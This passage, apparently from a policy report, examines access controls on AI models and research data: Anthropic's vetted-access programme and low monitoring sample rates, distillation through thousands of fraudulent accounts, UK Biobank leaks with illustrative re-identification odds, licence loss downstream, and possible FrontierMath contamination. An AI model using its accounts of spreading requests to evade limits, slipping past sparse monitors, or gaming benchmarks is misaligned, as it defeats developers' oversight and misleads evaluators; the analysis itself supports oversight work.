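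The same kind of access covers biology. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 and its successor Mythos 5.1 improved in biology as well as in cybersecurity, and it limits both models to vetted organisations. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a life sciences scheme under which vetted institutions could use a less restricted version of the model for work such as defence against biological attacks.

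Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the vetting works. Anthropic's programme page lists the launch partners and the price, but not how many applicants the company rejected or how many users it later removed. Without the number of rejections, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is selective or accepts nearly every applicant.

Anthropic has published more about misuse. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026, all of which used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, and credits the safeguards on those models. This is encouraging, but the report covers only what Anthropic detected. The group that used Mythos Preview in April went unnoticed for two weeks, and the main evidence that it meant no harm is its own account.

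#### Who reads the logs?

The value of logs depends on how long the developer keeps them and how much of them it examines. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to ai.rud.is. A hacking campaign or an attempt to develop a biological weapon may consist of many requests that each look harmless, so the pattern appears only when somebody looks at them together. Anthropic said it had caught several attacks from hijacked customer accounts only by doing this. But some customers use the models on condition that Anthropic keeps none of their data. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced a system in September 2026 that combines this condition with automated monitoring for misuse.

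Developers often examine only samples because examining everything is expensive. The risk report gives unusually precise sampling rates for Anthropic's internal use of its models. One monitor checked 25% of the important actions that common coding agents took, but only 0.2% of some other traffic. The blogger points out that the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

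If the monitor picks each exchange at random at that rate, with a probability of 0.002, the chance that it sees at least one of *k* harmful exchanges is 1 − 0.998ᵏ. That chance is about 18% for 100 exchanges and reaches 50% at 347. The monitor must then also recognise the exchange as harmful. These rates apply to Anthropic's own staff and systems, and it may check customers much more closely. Still, they show that a developer can log every exchange and review very few of them.

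The largest known lapse in Anthropic's controls involved people with permission to use its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, all traffic from the vendors that supply human feedback for training ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, which helps explain why the gap lasted eleven months.

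Anthropic then used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged only 62 transcripts that were not authorised safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. The review could cover only saved transcripts, and it may have missed cleverly disguised misuse. A developer that had given 50,000 people the weights would have had no transcripts to search.

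The two vendor incidents overlapped in time, though the blogger's account does not connect them. If the Mythos group got its access through the same feedback channel, it was also using the model without its biological classifiers.

### Distillation: copying a model through its answers

Distillation lets a company copy some of a model's skills without having its weights, by sending it a large set of questions or tasks and training another model on the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

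OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using the models' answers to build competing products, though distillation isn't illegal in itself. A customer who builds one this way has broken the agreement on permitted use and has also got past what Shevlane calls reproduction controls.

Anthropic gave the most detailed account of this in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and it said the companies reached the model through resellers that spread requests across many accounts. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee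 that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got round its restrictions by routing requests through third parties.

Limits on individual accounts did not stop the copying because it was spread over so many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a busy programmer might reach in an ordinary month. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement in risky areas such as coding, hacking or biology. To keep 24,000 accounts below that total, Anthropic would have to allow each one less than half a transcript. Limits therefore work only if the developer can tell that the accounts belong together, or can stop one customer from opening so many.

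On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported that month. Their advisory gave official support to the developers' complaints, but neither the agencies nor the developers are neutral. The US government is competing with China in AI, and the developers who detected the suspect accounts are commercial rivals of the companies they accuse.

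The replies dispute how much distillation matters more than whether it happens. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials, in talks with the US in July, had defended distillation as a standard technique. They have a point about the technique, but that doesn't address the complaint about false accounts. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

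That dispute would be hard to settle from the number of exchanges. A developer with skilled researchers and plenty of computing power might gain only a few months from 16 million answers, while a weaker one might gain much more. On the reported figures, DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges and relied far less on Claude than MiniMax did, though it may also have taken answers from other models or through accounts that Anthropic never found.

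#### Making the answers less useful

Because developers can't reliably keep distillers out, they also try to make the answers less useful for training. The reasoning that leads to an answer is the most valuable part to a distiller, since a model trained on it learns how to work through a problem. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary of this reasoning. With Fable 5, it also began paraphrasing the text a model writes between actions during a task. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites any such passage of 50 to 500 tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) in a shorter form.

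Anthropic tested these defences as a distiller would, by training base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, on transcripts from real use and measuring how much they improved. The defences clearly reduced the improvement in coding and hacking tasks, but the results in biology were mixed. A bug weakened the paraphrasing on one service for a few days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic describes the protection as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it. The defences also hinder honest researchers, who get the same summaries as a distiller when they try to study how Claude reasons.

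### Does server access protect capabilities or only weights?

Anthropic designed the security around its model weights to protect against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, and says it does not meet the standard needed to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes no other leading developer meets that standard either. It also expects stealing weights to become more attractive as developers close the easier routes. A company that can no longer open false accounts or learn much from a model's answers has more reason to try to steal the model itself.

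Capabilities are harder to contain. Every useful answer passes some of the model's skill to the customer, and a developer that sells millions of answers a day cannot inspect what each customer does with them. Other developers also reach similar capabilities through their own work, as they did with GPT-2. One writer, at ai.rud.is, already considers GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, as capable as Mythos 5. If that opinion is right, the restrictions on Mythos 5 now keep very little from attackers.

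A model should be harder to distil through a trusted-access programme than through a public service. With 200 known organisations, a developer has a realistic chance of noticing one that suddenly asks for tens of thousands of answers on unrelated subjects. Yet anyone who wants to distil Mythos 5 can use Fable 5 instead, which has the same weights and is open to the public. Fable 5's classifiers block the most dangerous requests, so a distiller would get few answers that directly teach hacking, but it could still collect answers that teach programming. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity as a direct result of its general ability to understand and modify complex software. A rival model that learned to program from Fable 5 might therefore gain some of the restricted skill.

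Delay is a more realistic goal than permanent secrecy. Project Glasswing needed to keep the model from attackers only until defenders had repaired the flaws it found. A two-week intrusion by curious users took away little of that time, and even someone who succeeds in distilling the model needs time to collect its answers and train another model on them. The delay needed depends on how fast the repairs go. By June, Anthropic was reporting that checking, disclosing and patching the large numbers of flaws the models found had become harder than finding them.

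## What does the UK Biobank case show about sharing data by contract?

Researchers widely use UK Biobank's health data to train and test AI models. For twelve years the charity shared the data much as Meta shared LLaMA, by letting approved applicants download a copy. The case is also unusually well documented. In June 2026, two months after somebody offered the data for sale in China, UK Biobank (2026) published a 55-page report by its Oversight Committee. The committee named the hospitals involved, and its chair admitted that the charity had been too slow to police researchers. Meta and Mistral published nothing comparable about their leaks.

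All five members of the committee already sat on UK Biobank's own committees, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, so calling it independent, as BioNews (2026) did, is generous. The committee did appoint an outside risk expert, who sat in on its interviews and wrote a separate commentary.

### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank recruited its 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and opened the data to researchers in 2012. Institutions that signed the material transfer agreement received de-identified records, without names, addresses or NHS numbers, and analysed them on their own computers. The committee notes that the technology behind today's secure research environments was not available in 2012. UK Biobank followed the Five Safes framework, but for its "safe setting" it relied on the recipient's promise to keep the data secure.

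At first, each project received specific data for a question its researchers had stated in advance. In 2016 and 2017, as genetic data became available, UK Biobank began allowing exploratory projects, which received broader datasets. Applications from abroad rose substantially, particularly from the United States. By mid-2024, tens of thousands of researchers on more than 4,000 projects had downloaded participant data.

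UK Biobank's genome sequences were too large for most institutions to store, so in 2021 it opened its Research Analysis Platform, a cloud service where researchers work on the data remotely. They could analyse the sequences only there, but could still download most other data for another three years. In July 2024 UK Biobank told researchers that new projects would have to use the platform, with a few exceptions. By the end of August it had marked every participant file it supplied on the platform as non-downloadable.

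Researchers could then take data out only by downloading files they had made themselves, such as their results, and nobody checked what was inside. A user could open a participant file, alter it, save it as a new file and download it as a result. Training and the contract forbade this, but no software prevented it. UK Biobank believes that the data offered for sale in April 2026 left the platform this way. The company that runs the platform looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

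UK Biobank knew about the gap. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that records from family doctors would stay off the platform until it had an output check. But other health records on the same people were already on the platform without that protection. UK Biobank had estimated that manual checks would need about 80 full-time staff, and it was already buying an automated system when the listings appeared. In *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026), medConfidential, a campaign group for medical privacy, accused UK Biobank of telling its funders that it ran a secure data environment while letting users take data out.

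### Three listings on a Chinese marketplace

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous source, presumably a researcher in China, told UK Biobank about the sale on Xianyu, an Alibaba marketplace where consumers sell to one another. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

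The listing in the original tip advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. Staff posed as buyers, and the seller sent them screenshots. UK Biobank's analysts used these to trace the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher then reported that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login, exported the data and put them up for sale.

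Tongji Hospital gave a similar explanation for another listing. It said a temporary employee who was not registered on the hospital's project had used a registered researcher's account to access and export the data. The hospital said it had inspected all the storage devices the employee used and found no other UK Biobank data.

The origin of the remaining listing is unresolved. It included a screenshot of participant codes that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the researcher in charge at Chao-Yang obtained details of the dataset from the seller and reported that the data were not the hospital's. UK Biobank analysed a copy and found that it had supplied the data to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Chao-Yang project's codes got into the listing.

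Even the two explanations that look complete rely on the institutions' own accounts. The committee wrote that UK Biobank had little opportunity to verify these accounts and did not know who the sellers were or what motivated them. A hospital facing a ban has an obvious reason to blame an outsider with a borrowed login. UK Biobank has since obtained platform logs going back to mid-2024, which it could use to check the accounts, although the committee warned that the logs may be incomplete.

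A second anonymous informant alleged on 25 April that MUMDATA, a Chinese data analysis and training company, was using participant data without permission. UK Biobank could not conclusively link the informant's sample to any project, but it traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's training materials to a project at Soochow University. It told the university to have the data removed and explain its relationship with the company.

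In both cases UK Biobank depended on a researcher who chose to write in, although it was already paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web. The known cases are all Chinese partly because UK Biobank searched a Chinese marketplace. According to *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, an editorial in the medical journal BMJ, about one in five successful applications came from China. A search of one marketplace cannot show whether successful applicants from other countries were more careful.

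UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, told participants on 23 April that the charity had been "advised that no sales had been made". This is reassuring but far from conclusive, because a private deal might leave no record on the marketplace. Xianyu sellers advertise on the site and deliver by other means, such as a cloud drive. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of the Tongji data, so at least one seller was able to deliver.

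### The copies still in circulation

UK Biobank could close its platform, but that did not affect the data researchers had already downloaded. Roughly 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their data, although all their agreements had ended and UK Biobank had reminded them. About 200 others held exemptions from the platform rule, typically until the end of 2026. UK Biobank had created these exemptions after researchers who work with medical images objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

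If those 700 are all among the 1,500 or so institutions that had permission to download data, nearly half of that group have not confirmed deletion. The share would be higher counting only institutions whose agreements had ended, because many of the 1,500 were still entitled to keep their copies. The backlog could also grow, because about 1,200 projects with downloaded data were still running in April 2026, and all are due to finish and delete their copies by April 2027.

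UK Biobank can suspend the access of an institution that fails to report. This threat does little to deter an institution that has finished its project and doesn't plan another. The committee wants UK Biobank to audit recipients according to risk instead of relying on their confirmations, and thinks the contract already allows this.

A laboratory that deletes its dataset on time but keeps an AI model trained on participant records may still hold some of the data without realising it. The committee warned of a "reasonable prospect" that somebody could prompt such a model to reproduce the records. It asked for an urgent review of this risk but gave no example of a model reproducing UK Biobank data.

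Downloaded copies also make it hard to see what people use the data for. UK Biobank compares each project's publications with the approved plan and checks that the authors include the registered researchers. This can catch a project that publishes work outside its plan, but not one that leaves such work unpublished. The committee acknowledged, without giving a number, that some researchers had used data for other purposes. According to the BMJ editorial, a group promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed in 2024 claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data.

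The number of people who took data off the platform after 2024 is also unknown. In *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, medConfidential criticises the committee for publishing no analysis of how many users had used the download function, or for which data. One group the committee listed was institutions that may have downloaded participant data against the rules, and this was the only group it gave no figure for.

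### Accidental uploads to GitHub

Researchers have also exposed participant data by accident, probably far more often than anyone has tried to sell it. Many journals ask authors to publish the code behind their results, and most researchers use GitHub for this. If the data is in the same folder as the code, or the code contains some of the data, a careless upload makes both public.

Collins (2026) wrote that UK Biobank first detected such an upload in 2022 and had the researcher remove it. That October, UK Biobank reminded researchers in *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories (e.g. GitHub)* (2022) that putting participant data on code-sharing sites was unacceptable. Uploads still became more common in 2025, as journals increasingly encouraged authors to share code. In March 2026 the Guardian reported on the uploads. One exposed dataset contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates,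 for more than 400,000 participants, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

When UK Biobank cannot get a file removed by asking, it sends GitHub a takedown notice under US copyright law. The Guardian's investigation found at least 80 of these notices. In late April, Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who tracks the notices, reported 110 in *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, writing under the username Cynddl. Those notices targeted 197 repositories (project folders) belonging to 170 developers around the world.

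Rocher's count is later, which probably explains much of the gap between 80 and 110, particularly as the Guardian's figure was a minimum. The figure of 197 is higher again because it is a count of repositories, and one notice can cover several. None of these figures is a count of leaks. Rocher describes the notices as a last resort for when UK Biobank cannot identify the user, so the figures would not include an upload that a researcher took down on request. After the committee reported, Rocher said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security at UK Biobank* that the number of public leaks over the previous year was in the hundreds.

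UK Biobank now scans code-sharing sites every day and requires all researchers to take data security training. Since 30 April 2026, its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run their files through a checking tool before posting them to GitHub. Researchers must also register any public code accounts they hold, which should make it easier to contact the right person. According to its data security page, UK Biobank has suspended a major US university, which the page does not name, because a researcher there was careless with the data.

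These measures work only if researchers remember to use them, and a daily scan can find a file only after it has been public for some time. The committee thinks the real remedy is to remove the copies. If the data never leave the platform, a researcher who uploads a folder of code cannot expose a participant file with it.

### Could somebody identify a participant?

The seriousness of these leaks depends largely on whether anyone can connect a record to a person. To prevent this, UK Biobank leaves out names, rare occupations, exact dates of birth and doctors' free-text notes, and it blurs the faces in brain scans. It releases location only on request, usually to the nearest square kilometre. It knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation in the 14 years since access began.

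In March, however, the Guardian used details that a volunteer had provided about her health to find her record in the exposed data. Collins argued that this was not a failure of confidentiality, because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. But Rocher concluded from the same test that two facts can be enough to identify someone in the leaked data.

Suppose a file lists the birth month and hospital admission dates of 400,000 people born over 30 years, or 360 months. Somebody looking for a colleague in the file knows the colleague's birth month and the day the colleague went into hospital. About 1,110 other people share the birth month. If everyone had *s* hospital stays, spread evenly over the 7,305 days in 20 years, the chance that none of those 1,110 went in on the same day is (1 − *s*/7,305)¹¹¹⁰.

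| Known facts | One stay each | Five stays each |
|---|---|---|
| Birth month and hospital date | about 86% | about 47% |
| The same, plus sex | about 93% | about 68% |

Each percentage is the chance that only one record fits. If only one does, the searcher can read everything else in it. These figures are illustrative. Real hospital stays cluster on weekdays and among people who are often ill, which makes some matches less certain. Knowing the reason for the stay makes them more certain. The searcher must also know that the colleague took part in UK Biobank, because otherwise the only matching record could be a stranger's.

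UK Biobank is probably right that nobody could easily put names to all 500,000 records. The danger is greater for a person someone already knows something about, such as a colleague, a former partner or a politician. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, since a person who looked up a neighbour in a leaked file would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. Rocher and Morley (2026), in *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, accuse the charity of playing down the exposure.

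The committee was more cautious than Collins had been in March. It accepted that a motivated person could, though not easily, identify a participant by combining UK Biobank data with other public information, and it found that hard evidence on the size of the risk was lacking. It asked for a statistical study that accounts for recent AI models, including Anthropic's Claude and Mythos, and for what participants reveal on social media.

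### Bans, inquiries and a long closure

UK Biobank banned four hospitals from using its data: Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union. It may reconsider the bans on the last two when it finishes investigating the unresolved listing. It also began closing the other projects at Second Xiangya and Tongji. Central South University, which Second Xiangya is part of, kept its own projects, but UK Biobank asked it for assurances about the hospital.

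These bans mostly affect colleagues of the people who reportedly took the data. The postgraduate and the temporary employee were never registered, so UK Biobank had no access to revoke. The postgraduate had to delete the data, and the committee reported no other penalty for either.

They could in principle be prosecuted. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is looking into whether a third party committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers obtaining or disclosing personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls them. Britain would find it difficult to prosecute somebody in China. The ICO has also questioned UK Biobank about the incident, and the charity replied by the 5 May deadline. No outcome of either inquiry was public by early December 2026.

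The Oversight Committee made nine recommendations, and UK Biobank's board accepted them all:

1. Report incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours.
2. Be able to email or post a message to every participant on the same day.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of its data and systems.
4. Review the whole access procedure, including monitoring and the use of tougher sanctions.
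5. Set up a dedicated team to look for misuse and exposed data.
6. Get recipients to delete downloaded data, and audit them according to risk.
7. Prevent anyone from downloading participant-level data from the platform.
8. Commission research into re-identification, together with other data holders.
9. Review how much risk of data exposure the board is willing to accept.

Most participants seem to have been willing to stay. By 22 May, UK Biobank had confirmed 158 withdrawals, about one for every 2,700 participants it could contact. Earlier press reports about Chinese researchers using the data had led to 166 withdrawals. The committee found that participants were most upset that they first heard the news from the media. UK Biobank had agreed with the government not to announce anything before a minister's statement to Parliament, and then took two weeks to finish sending its emails and letters.

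#### Months without access

Researchers who had kept to their agreements suffered most from the closure. On 23 April, UK Biobank shut the platform at the government's request, stopped all running analyses and emailed 28,582 researchers. Some replied that they would miss thesis deadlines or milestones in funded projects. UK Biobank covered their storage costs and did not charge for the analyses it had interrupted.

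UK Biobank also kept missing its own dates for reopening. It first expected to reopen in early May, then planned a phased reopening from September. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) promised every project a six-month extension. Researchers would not be able to export results at first. Later in the year, a small number would be able to do so through manual checks, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. In mid-September, researchers were still asking on the same page when they would regain access.

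UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists three conditions for the restart. Outside experts had to confirm that the platform was secure, the government bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each researcher's project and institution had to be fully compliant. The last condition gives UK Biobank a way to reduce its deletion backlog, because an institution that wants to resume one project must first account for the data from all its finished ones. UK Biobank still has no leverage over institutions that have no projects to resume.

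On 22 October, Collins announced that an independent security company had cleared the platform. The Chinese news organisation Caixin reported on 13 November that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health-data bodies. By then the platform had been closed for nearly seven months, longer than the promised extension. The University of Manchester's notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes the dataset as reopening in stages. UK Biobank has also stopped accepting applications for new projects, and hoped to resume in late 2026.

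UK Biobank provided generous access for many years but performed poorly as a provider in 2026. The long closure happened partly because it had no output check. With a working check, it might have been able to suspend only the hospitals involved and let everyone else keep working, as Anthropic did when it closed one vendor's route to Mythos Preview.

### Was it a mistake to trust vetted institutions?

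Critics fault the whole arrangement. The Next Web argued in April that open data sharing assumes everyone who receives the data will follow the rules, and that a breach by trusted researchers is worse than a hack because no firewall can prevent it. The Oversight Committee's later findings raise doubt about whether trusted researchers were always responsible. If the hospitals' accounts are true, people UK Biobank had never vetted took the data in two of the three cases. Stricter vetting of the registered researchers would then have made little difference unless it also stopped others from using their logins.

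The contract was more useful after a breach, because UK Biobank knew which institution had signed for the data in each traced project, could demand an explanation and could enforce a ban. But this helped only once somebody had noticed the listings and UK Biobank had traced the data. Another limit is that researchers can break the contract by accident, as most of those behind the GitHub uploads presumably did.

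Defenders of the scheme emphasise that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data and published over 18,000 papers. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre argued that no use of data is free of risk, and that society has to weigh possible harm to participants against the knowledge that everyone gains. *Nature* took a similar position in *Open data is key to genomics research* (2026), supporting open data provided the information can be kept safe.

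This defence is strongest for the early years. In 2012, UK Biobank could not have offered a platform to thousands of researchers, so without downloads there would realistically have been much less research. The defence is weaker after 2021, when the charity had a platform but kept sending out copies, although it considered the platform unsuitable for many kinds of work until 2024. It is weakest after UK Biobank agreed in 2025 that family doctors' records needed an output check. From then on, the charity was relying on researchers' promises to protect the rest of the data on the platform while accepting that promises were not enough for those records.

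## Do recipients keep to the uses they were allowed?

Many recipients don't keep to the permitted uses, though often nothing suggests that they meant to break the terms. Software developers routinely drop the restrictions attached to AI models, probably because few read the licences. Other recipients can't tell from the terms whether their intended use is allowed. A few people break clear terms on purpose, and one group discussed by email how to disguise its aims. These causes need different remedies. Training may help researchers who have never read the contract, but it won't stop those who plan to get round it.

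### Restrictions that disappear downstream

Many AI licences forbid particular uses, such as surveillance, and require people who build on a model to include the same terms. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured how often programmers include those terms. The team, at Queen's University in Canada, gathered data on about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub for Python programs that used any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. It kept only programs with code that loads a model, which excluded those that only mention one in a comment. This left about 7,000 models and 136,000 software projects.

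The table gives the share of cases in which a project had the same type of licence as the model it used.

| Model's licence | What it asks for | Projects with the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | mainly credit to the author | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | the same or a compatible licence on anything built from the work | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | no commercial use | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | a weaker form of copyleft | 1.7% |
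| AI-specific | often a ban on certain uses | 0.4% |

Jewitt and colleagues classed 35.5% of the links between a model and a project as licence conflicts. That figure depends heavily on how one interprets AI-specific licences. The same data gave 3.2% under the European Union's compatibility rules, which were designed for conventional software. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the project had a permissive one. If these were not counted as conflicts, the rate would be about 5%.

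A missing licence does not prove misuse. A program that loads a model by name may not contain a copy of it, because the user's computer can download the weights from Hugging Face, where the original licence still applies. Whether the programmer must repeat the licence is then a legal question. A program that omits a ban on surveillance may also have a harmless use, such as sorting recipes. The study measured how often programmers drop the licence terms, but nobody has counted how many users then use the models in forbidden ways.

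A later study by the same team, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to a program that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where all three had one, 37.5% of chains lost at least one type of licence along the way. AI-specific licences carried over from model to program 4.2% of the time, which is ten times the earlier figure but still very rare. StarCoder, a widely used model for writing code, has such a licence, and 314 of the 321 licensed programs that use the model dropped that licence.

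These chains include only models whose makers declare their training data, about 7% of the models on Hugging Face. The makers of the other 93% could follow licences more or less closely.

Ignorance probably explains more of this than defiance. Programmers have had decades of practice with copyleft, and their compliance software warns them about it, which may be why they keep its terms more often than other restrictions. According to Jewitt and colleagues, no tool tracks a licence from Hugging Face to GitHub. In 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects in the 2025 study, the developer could have complied by choosing a different licence, so most breaches would have been easy to avoid. The team suggests convenience and limited awareness as reasons, but it did not ask the developers.

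Permissive licences require little more than a copy of the licence text and a copyright notice, but even these are often missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels lacked the full licence text, so anyone who downloads one of those models has to look up the terms elsewhere. In the same study, 74.2% of GitHub programs included both the text and a copyright notice. Programmers on GitHub expect every project to have a licence file, but people who share models haven't yet adopted that habit.

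A download form like Meta's avoids part of this problem, because applicants must at least accept the licence before they get the weights. But only the first recipient sees the form, so someone who later installs a program built on the model may never learn that the model had restrictions.

### When the terms don't settle the question

PhysioNet is a website that distributes medical research data. Its best-known collection, MIMIC, contains de-identified hospital records. To get them, researchers sign a licence promising not to share access with anyone else. When chatbots became popular, researchers asked whether they could paste the records into one, and PhysioNet had to decide how the licence applied.

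PhysioNet said in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) that sending MIMIC data to ChatGPT, or to a company like OpenAI through an API, counts as sharing it with a third party. The text of the records goes to the company's servers, where the company might store it, train on it or let staff read it. But PhysioNet suggested several commercial services that researchers could use, including Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models, as long as they opted out of human review.

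The agreements that protect datasets and those that protect AI models conflict here. Microsoft reviews some requests to catch people who abuse its models, but PhysioNet pointed out that researchers have no right to let Microsoft process MIMIC data for that purpose. Researchers who use MIMIC data with these models therefore have to opt out of the review, which removes some of Microsoft's monitoring for abuse.

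In September 2025 PhysioNet replaced its list of services with a set of conditions. *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends that researchers run models on their own computers. Anyone who uses a cloud service must make sure that it doesn't keep any of the data, train on them or let people review them. Researchers should not use a service if they can't fully verify how it handles data.

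Careful researchers could read this notice in opposite ways, because it repeats that the agreement prohibits sending the data through APIs and then explains how to choose an API. A researcher can check a service's settings but cannot inspect the company's servers, so the demand for full verification would rule out almost every commercial service if taken literally. PhysioNet says it can't verify these services either, and it leaves the decision and the responsibility for it to the researcher.

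We don't know how many researchers follow the rule. A breach would be hard to spot because PhysioNet cannot see what a researcher types into a chatbot, and the company that runs the chatbot cannot easily tell that the text came from MIMIC.

PhysioNet has been clearer about models that researchers train on the records. In *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), it asks researchers to treat any such model as sensitive and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the original data. This addresses the risk, raised by UK Biobank's committee in 2026, that a model might reproduce the records it was trained on.

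#### Datasets that people kept using after withdrawal

Licences can also leave out whether people who already have a copy of a dataset may keep using it after its owner withdraws it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found nothing on this in the licences of several image datasets that their owners had taken offline. One was MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrities' faces that Microsoft had published. An earlier study had found 21 GitHub projects still using it after the withdrawal. By December 2022 the number was down to four, although the two studies may have searched differently.

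Academic papers suggest much wider use. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a study by Peng, Mathur and Narayanan of withdrawn datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, which contains surveillance footage from a university campus. Months after the withdrawals, researchers had used the datasets hundreds of times in published papers and were still using them in peer-reviewed work.

Some of those researchers probably never heard about the withdrawal, and others may have thought it didn't apply to copies they already had. Without a term about withdrawal, it is hard to say they broke an agreement. An owner who deletes a download page may not know who holds copies. A signed contract like UK Biobank's works better because it names the recipient and requires deletion.

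### FrontierMath: a promise that nobody wrote down

A benchmark is a set of questions researchers use to measure what a model can do, and it is accurate only while the questions are new to the model. Suppose a model can solve a share *p* of new problems, and its developer has trained it on the answers to a share *c* of the test. If the model recalls all those answers, its expected score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. A model that could solve 10% of new problems would score 28% on average if it had been trained on the answers to a fifth of the test. Test makers therefore try to keep their questions secret.

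Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. Epoch required the mathematicians who wrote the problems to sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25% on the benchmark (Fortune, 2025). The same day, in a new version of the FrontierMath paper, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support.

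The mathematicians had written their problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 a contractor complained about this in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any developer's models on the problems but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

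OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was less formal. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote in reply to the LessWrong post that the two organisations had a "verbal agreement". Several readers urged Epoch to get it in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that this would help much, since nobody outside OpenAI could easily check whether it had kept its word. Another reader answered that breaking a written promise would at least be a bigger legal risk if a whistleblower came forward. Both have a point, but Epoch could easily have asked for a written promise.

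The promise was also narrow, since the published descriptions of the verbal agreement mention only training. A developer can improve a model's score without training on any of the problems, by running many experimental versions on the test, keeping the methods that score best and repeating. After enough rounds, the score partly reflects choices that happen to suit this test. Epoch's lead mathematician confirmed that OpenAI had used the dataset to evaluate o3 itself, and repeated testing of experimental versions may also have been within the terms.

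None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. The lead mathematician personally believed the o3 score was legitimate, though he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. When Fortune's article appeared, OpenAI had not told the magazine whether it had used its access in training.

Epoch planned to check for such problems with the 50 held-back solutions. A much higher score on the other 250 problems would suggest that a model's developer had used the answers. But 50 is a small sample. For a model that scores about 25% on both sets, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)), or about 6.7 percentage points. Even if both sets were equally hard, the gap would have to reach about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The check could expose wholesale memorisation but would probably miss a smaller advantage.

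#### What Epoch disclosed late

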